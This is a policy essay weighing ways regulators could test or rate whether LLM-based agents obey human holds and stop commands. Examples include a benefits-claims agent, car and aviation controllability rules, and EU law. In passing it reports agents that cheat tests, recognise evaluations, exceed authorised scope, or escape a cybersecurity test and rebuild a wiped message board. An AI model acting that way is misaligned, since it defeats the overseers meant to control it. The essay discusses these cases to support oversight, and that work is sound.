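Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that regulators cannot assume untested agents are safe. They want developers to test each system under adversarial conditions before release and show that it "remains controllable" and stays within set limits. They compare this with stress tests for banks and crash tests for cars. The UK has already legislated for something similar. Reed and colleagues note that its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is effectively a driving test for self-driving vehicles.

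*Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, gives good reasons to doubt that this would work for AI in general. A regulator that writes a uniform test has to assume the products are fairly alike and their problems have known causes. AI systems differ in design, data and use, and they change quickly. A self-driving car only has to drive, but an assistant built on a general-purpose model might both decide benefit claims and order office furniture, and a test of one task would be weak evidence about the other.

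Coglianese and Crum make an exception for AI that does a narrow, well-defined job or is part of a larger technical system. They think it would be reasonable to test an AI-assisted brake the same way as any other brake. The claims agent is closer to the brake than to the general assistant, because it has a few tools and makes one kind of decision. A regulator could therefore write a hold test for agents that decide benefit claims. It would need a different test for agents that screen job applicants, so it would have ratings for particular uses but no general rating of AI agents.

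### Whether agents differ enough to rate

If every agent responded equally well to correction in a given harness, a regulator could test only the harness. The UK AI Security Institute's cheating rates suggest that models differ, but those rates come from runs in which nobody intervened, and a model that respects a limit set in advance may still ignore a correction.

The evidence that agents differ in how they respond to a person is therefore weaker than a regulator would want, but it could be improved quickly. An evaluator could run two models in the same harness and use a caseworker's account to send each one back for the right file 300 times. At two minutes a claim, the comparison would take about 20 hours of running time. If both models acted on the correction equally often, and further pairs gave the same result, the case for rating the model's response would be much weaker.

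### What a pass mark would involve

Suppose a regulator requires agents to obey at least 99% of holds. If an agent obeys 300 holds out of 300, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the agent meets the standard on claims like those in the test. For a standard of 99.9%, the agent would have to obey about 3,000 holds without a failure to give the same confidence.

Requiring a perfect run would often fail good products, though. An agent that actually obeys 99.5% of holds would fail a 300-hold test 78% of the time, even though it is better than the rule requires. The provider could run more holds and the regulator could allow a few failures. The extra holds would be affordable for short claims but expensive for work that takes all day.

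A more serious difficulty is that an agent may recognise the test, or may have been trained on its official wording. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a warning from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that safeguards designed today may not hold once systems can understand them and plan around them. A regulator could reply that an imperfect test can still remove bad products, since an agent that ignores holds even when it detects that it is being watched should not be on sale. That argument supports a minimum standard, but it gives little reason to rank the agents that pass, because the differences between them may only reflect how much each was trained on the test.

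### How the car industry grades controllability

Engineers have graded controllability in cars for years. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles. It defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reproduces this definition in a report on lane-keeping systems.

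Engineers assign each hazardous event to a class, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes the class as an estimate of the probability that the driver, or someone else at risk, can gain enough control to avoid the harm. In practice, engineers estimate the share of drivers who could avoid it.

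The engineers then combine the class with the severity of the harm and the likelihood of the situation. The result is a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the most severe injuries, the levels are:

| Probability of the situation | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or uncontrollable |
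|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

This resembles an on-site test more than a rating, because the class belongs to an event in a particular situation. In an example from NHTSA's report, a car moves sideways unexpectedly. Engineers may give this hazard a lower safety level when assessing the brakes, because they assume the driver can still steer, but they can't assume that when assessing the steering. A bad class means the manufacturer must engineer the system more strictly, but it doesn't by itself keep the car off the market.

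A benefits office could use the same approach. A wrong refusal that waits for a caseworker's approval might be C1, and one that goes out immediately would be C3, even if the same model wrote both.

The report also covers cases where nobody is available to take over. Its analysts did not trust drivers of partly automated cars to be ready, because studies of distracted drivers measured times ranging from 0.7 seconds for a steering response to about ten seconds for attention to return to the road. They added a separate case for a driver who is not engaged. For the two highest levels of automation, they assumed C3 throughout, because they found no clear guidance in the standard and some designs have no steering wheel. For a claims agent that runs overnight, the equivalent would be to assume that no caseworker can stop it and to require stronger safeguards in the harness.

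Van Eikema Hommes identifies two weaknesses that a rating for agents would probably share. Good evidence requires testing each new design on a properly chosen sample of drivers, but engineers have to assign the class before they know the design's details. A favourable class can also give a severe hazard a low rating. In one example, adaptive cruise control fails to slow a car enough on a tight exit ramp, which could cause a fatal collision. The scenario is still rated QM, partly on the assumption that drivers can easily take over. The hazard's final rating may be higher, since the standard uses the worst scenario for each hazard, but it is unclear what evidence supports the assumption.

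The provider of a claims agent would also be tempted to claim that caseworkers will catch incorrect letters, because it could then spend less on preventing them. When reliable data are missing, Van Eikema Hommes considers it most conservative to judge the risk by severity alone. A regulator could likewise give a provider no credit for controllability until it has test results.

The comparison with cars fails in one important respect. A car with working steering turns when the driver turns the wheel, so most of the uncertainty is about the driver. At the benefits office, the caseworker may not react in time, and even if she does, the agent may not do what she asks.

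### How aviation law tests an aeroplane

The US rule for large aeroplanes is the closest precedent for a rating. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014) requires an aeroplane to be "safely controllable and maneuverable" during take-off, climb, level flight, descent and landing. The pilot must be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, even if the most critical engine suddenly fails.

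The rule also sets the greatest force that a pilot may have to apply in the tests, in pounds:

| Use of the controls | Pitch (nose up or down) | Roll | Yaw (nose left or right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with two hands | 75 | 50 | – |
| Short, with one hand | 50 | 25 | – |
| Short, with the rudder pedals | – | – | 150 |
| Prolonged | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still refers to these control-force limits, which are based on what an ordinary pilot can manage. Aircraft are then tested against them. A similar rule for claims agents could require, for example, that a caseworker of ordinary skill be able to stop the agent from sending a letter within ten seconds by giving one plainly worded instruction, even while the records system is down.

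The aviation rule also forbids controls so light that a pilot can easily overstress the aeroplane by accident. An agent that stops whenever a claimant's letter contains the word "hold" is similarly oversensitive, so a sensible pass mark would limit false stops too.

Even this rule requires assessing the complete aeroplane, in icy conditions and with an engine out, not the engine alone. By analogy, it supports rating the product an office buys, but not the model inside it.

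Agents are also much harder to test than aeroplanes. An instrument can measure a pull of 50 pounds, and an aeroplane in the same condition will need about the same pull next week. An agent may respond differently to the same instruction on two runs, it may recognise that it is being tested, and an update may change its behaviour overnight. Regulators could copy the form of the aviation rule, but they would need many more repetitions and a new test for each significant update.

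A newer rule, *§ 22.105* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), requires light-sport aircraft to be "consistently and predictably controllable" but contains no force figures. A legislature can therefore require controllability by name and leave the measurements to be settled elsewhere.

### Where existing rules could hold a test

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires a result, effective human oversight, without setting a numerical threshold. The requirement applies to the AI system, but the abilities the article lists are those of the people overseeing it, and the provider may leave some of the oversight measures to the organization using the system.

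An assessor therefore can't apply Article 14 to the model alone, and applying it to the product requires assumptions about the staff. The best reading is that the article tests the product in the setup the provider designed it for. An agent with no stop control would fail. But an agent that obeys 70% of hold commands and one that obeys 99% might both pass, because the article has no scale for comparing them.

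The draft European standard on logging and human oversight could give providers something close to a controllability rating, without any change to the Act, if the final version contains a hold test with a pass mark. If it requires only design features and procedures, assessors will check whether the stop button exists and whether the manual explains it.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to assessing the model itself. It says that developers of the most capable models should assess systemic risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code is not aimed at a company that builds a claims agent on someone else's model.

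An assessment at that level would also be too general for the benefits office. Reed and colleagues make this point about the documents the AI Act requires from model developers. A developer must record known biases in its training data, but it does not have to work out how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and it probably could not.

China's rules on the ethics review of AI are more direct, because they make "controllable and trustworthy" a review criterion. A reviewer therefore has clear grounds to ask for a hold test. But a committee could also rely on a design document and an emergency plan, and two committees could reach different verdicts on the same agent unless they used the same test.

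Some developers have adopted their own rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and opened it to six weeks of public comment. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic's rules also forbid its models to resist shutdown. A regulator would still need to know how often models break these rules.

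OpenAI has gone further and acted on a test result. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best available evidence that a developer will withhold a model over this kind of failure.

OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that regulators will do the same. OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and could have decided otherwise. The decision also concerned limits set in advance, so it does not show how the model responded when a person told it to stop. To base a rule on the decision, a regulator would need to know the model's score, the score required, and whether an outside laboratory could reproduce both.

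### Whether other safeguards are enough

A sceptic could argue that a controllability rating is unnecessary, even if it is possible. If the harness holds every letter until a caseworker approves it, the agent can't send a wrong refusal by itself, however badly it responds to correction. The office can also have a duty to supervise the agent. If claimants can sue over mistakes, the provider has a reason to run its own tests.

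Limits on access are the best of these safeguards for a narrow agent like the benefits office's, but they are less dependable for a capable agent with broad access. In OpenAI's incident with agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test, the company rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

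Duties on the office have a different weakness. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may not know about the risks it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, the suppliers may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when somebody combines their products. The office's duties under the AI Act are also mostly duties of care, so it has to make sure that monitoring takes place but does not guarantee that no harm will follow.

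A rating would give the office information that it cannot easily produce itself. So would a rule requiring providers to publish their hold-test results, without any pass mark. Publication would be easier to introduce because regulators would not have to agree on a passing score, but it would be less useful to a small office with no one to interpret the results.

Liability comes too late to protect the first claimants, and may put little pressure on the provider afterwards. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains that someone who sues over an agent's mistake must identify a harm, trace it to a responsible party and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. All three are harder when several companies built the agent and nobody predicted its behaviour. A claimant who lost two months of benefit might also spend more on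 the case than she could recover.

Regulators can also be lenient. Reed and colleagues observe that rules which appear to demand a result, whatever the reason for failure, become less strict once a regulator has issued guidance. An organisation that followed the guidance and still failed may only have to put things right for the future.

An on-site test or compulsory publication would close many of these gaps. Ratings are most needed for capable agents with broad access, because an office cannot easily confine them, but a uniform test works worst for these agents.

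### Measuring agency instead

Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators measure agency, which they distinguish from intelligence. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking people) and goal persistence (how far it pursues a goal despite obstacles).

They propose to read these properties from the model's internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. The same technique would adjust the properties. If h is the model's internal state at some layer and v is a direction associated with persistence, the software replaces h with:

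h + αv

It changes α, the strength of the adjustment, until a second probe gives the desired reading on a scale from −1 to 1. Boddy and Joseph compare the control to a volume dial.

A regulator could then cap persistence at, say, 0.2 for agents that decide benefit claims, or cap it for all agents to prevent society-wide harm. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Measuring internal activity is attractive because it might be harder for an agent to disguise than its behaviour during a test.

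Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical validation. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a provider renting a closed model lacks. Agency is also not the opposite of controllability, since the office wants its agent to persist when a payslip is missing but give way when a caseworker says "hold". Both are obstacles to finishing the claim, and a single persistence score might not distinguish between them. A cap low enough to make the agent yield could also make it give up on difficult claims.

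### Naming an owner and an expiry date

Rosenbacke and colleagues (October 2026) focus more on who has the power to stop a system. They distinguish technical control, whether anyone can in fact stop the system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

They propose a register of agents. Each entry would list a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but warn that the figures are rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

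A benefits office could set up such a register in a week. Suppose a manager creates an agent in January to clear a backlog and then changes jobs. If the agent has a June expiry date and the harness enforces it, the agent would stop by itself. Otherwise, it might still be sending letters under last year's income limit when the next manager discovers it.

This is a duty on the operator, with a small on-site test. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an untested power to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact". They want organisations to publish whether anyone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. They also accept that institutional control depends on technical control. If the owner presses the button and the agent carries on through another tool, the register will help the inquiry identify her, but it will not help the claimant.

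### Regulating how the office manages the agent

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash, to fixed guardrails. It requires a firm to identify its own risks, write a plan to address them, monitor the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that similar rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, but warn that good results are never guaranteed.

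This would suit an office whose agent changes every month, because the plan can change too. Its weakness is that the person overseeing the agent may not be paying attention. Coglianese and Crum themselves describe a fatal 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but did not classify her correctly. The driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

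They would also require a stronger leash for a tool that has behaved badly before. To apply that principle to an agent with no record, a regulator would need some evidence of how the agent responds to control. A regulator could therefore combine the two ideas by requiring every office to run hold tests and act on the results, while letting each office design tests that fit its own work.

### Classifying agents by autonomy

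Interface proposes five levels of autonomy, based on the range of an agent's tasks, its access to outside tools, and whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts. At the two lowest levels, the user would keep most of the liability for harm. Responsibility would begin to move to developers at the third and fourth levels, and they would bear more of it at the fifth. Interface based the proposal on UK law on self-driving vehicles, which moves liability away from the person in the car when the car is driving itself.

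An assessor could work out much of an agent's level from its design, which takes far less work than running thousands of holds. Developers would also have a reason to add emergency overrides, since giving users more control could reduce the developers' liability.

An agent's level of autonomy is a poor substitute for testing whether people can control it. An agent that works alone all night may still stop as soon as someone tells it to, while one that asks permission at every step may lead a caseworker to approve everything without reading it. Van Eikema Hommes gives a similar warning about a US military standard that classifies software partly by its autonomy. Semi-autonomous software is not necessarily safer, because aviation operators have become confused about which mode their system was in.

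### What would favour each outcome

Regulators will probably rely mainly on operator duties for the next few years, because these are already in the AI Act and can be enforced without an agreed measure of controllability. On-site tests are the most likely addition. They use the real screens and staff, and an office can start with 30 invented claims. Ratings are plausible for narrow products once evaluators agree on a standard test. A single rating for every kind of agent seems unlikely unless someone finds a measure that works across very different tasks.

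British financial regulation may give an early indication of whether regulators will assess controllability directly. According to Reed and colleagues, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. They also expected major AI providers to come partly within financial regulation by then, as critical suppliers. The stress tests will effectively be on-site tests if they require a bank to halt an agent in the middle of its work, but they will provide no evidence about controllability if they cover only market losses.

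Several events would make on-site tests more likely elsewhere:

- public buyers write a witnessed stop test into their contracts;
- guidance on Article 14 tells assessors to include staffing and working hours;
- incident reports show one office stopping an agent that another office, using the same product, could not stop.

Regulators would probably continue to rely on operator duties alone if the European standard lists only procedures, or if hold-test results vary so much between versions that they are out of date by the time they are published. If authorities issue the first penalties to offices for untrained or absent staff and never ask how the agent responded, providers will have little reason to measure its response.

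A rating would become more likely if independent laboratories tested the same agents in the same harness, using instructions the developers had not seen, and got the same ranking. Another strong sign would be an insurer charging less for agents with better hold-test results, because it would be risking its own money on the measurement. A third would be a developer shelving a model, as OpenAI did, and publishing both the model's score and the score it had required, which would give regulators a specific pass mark to debate.
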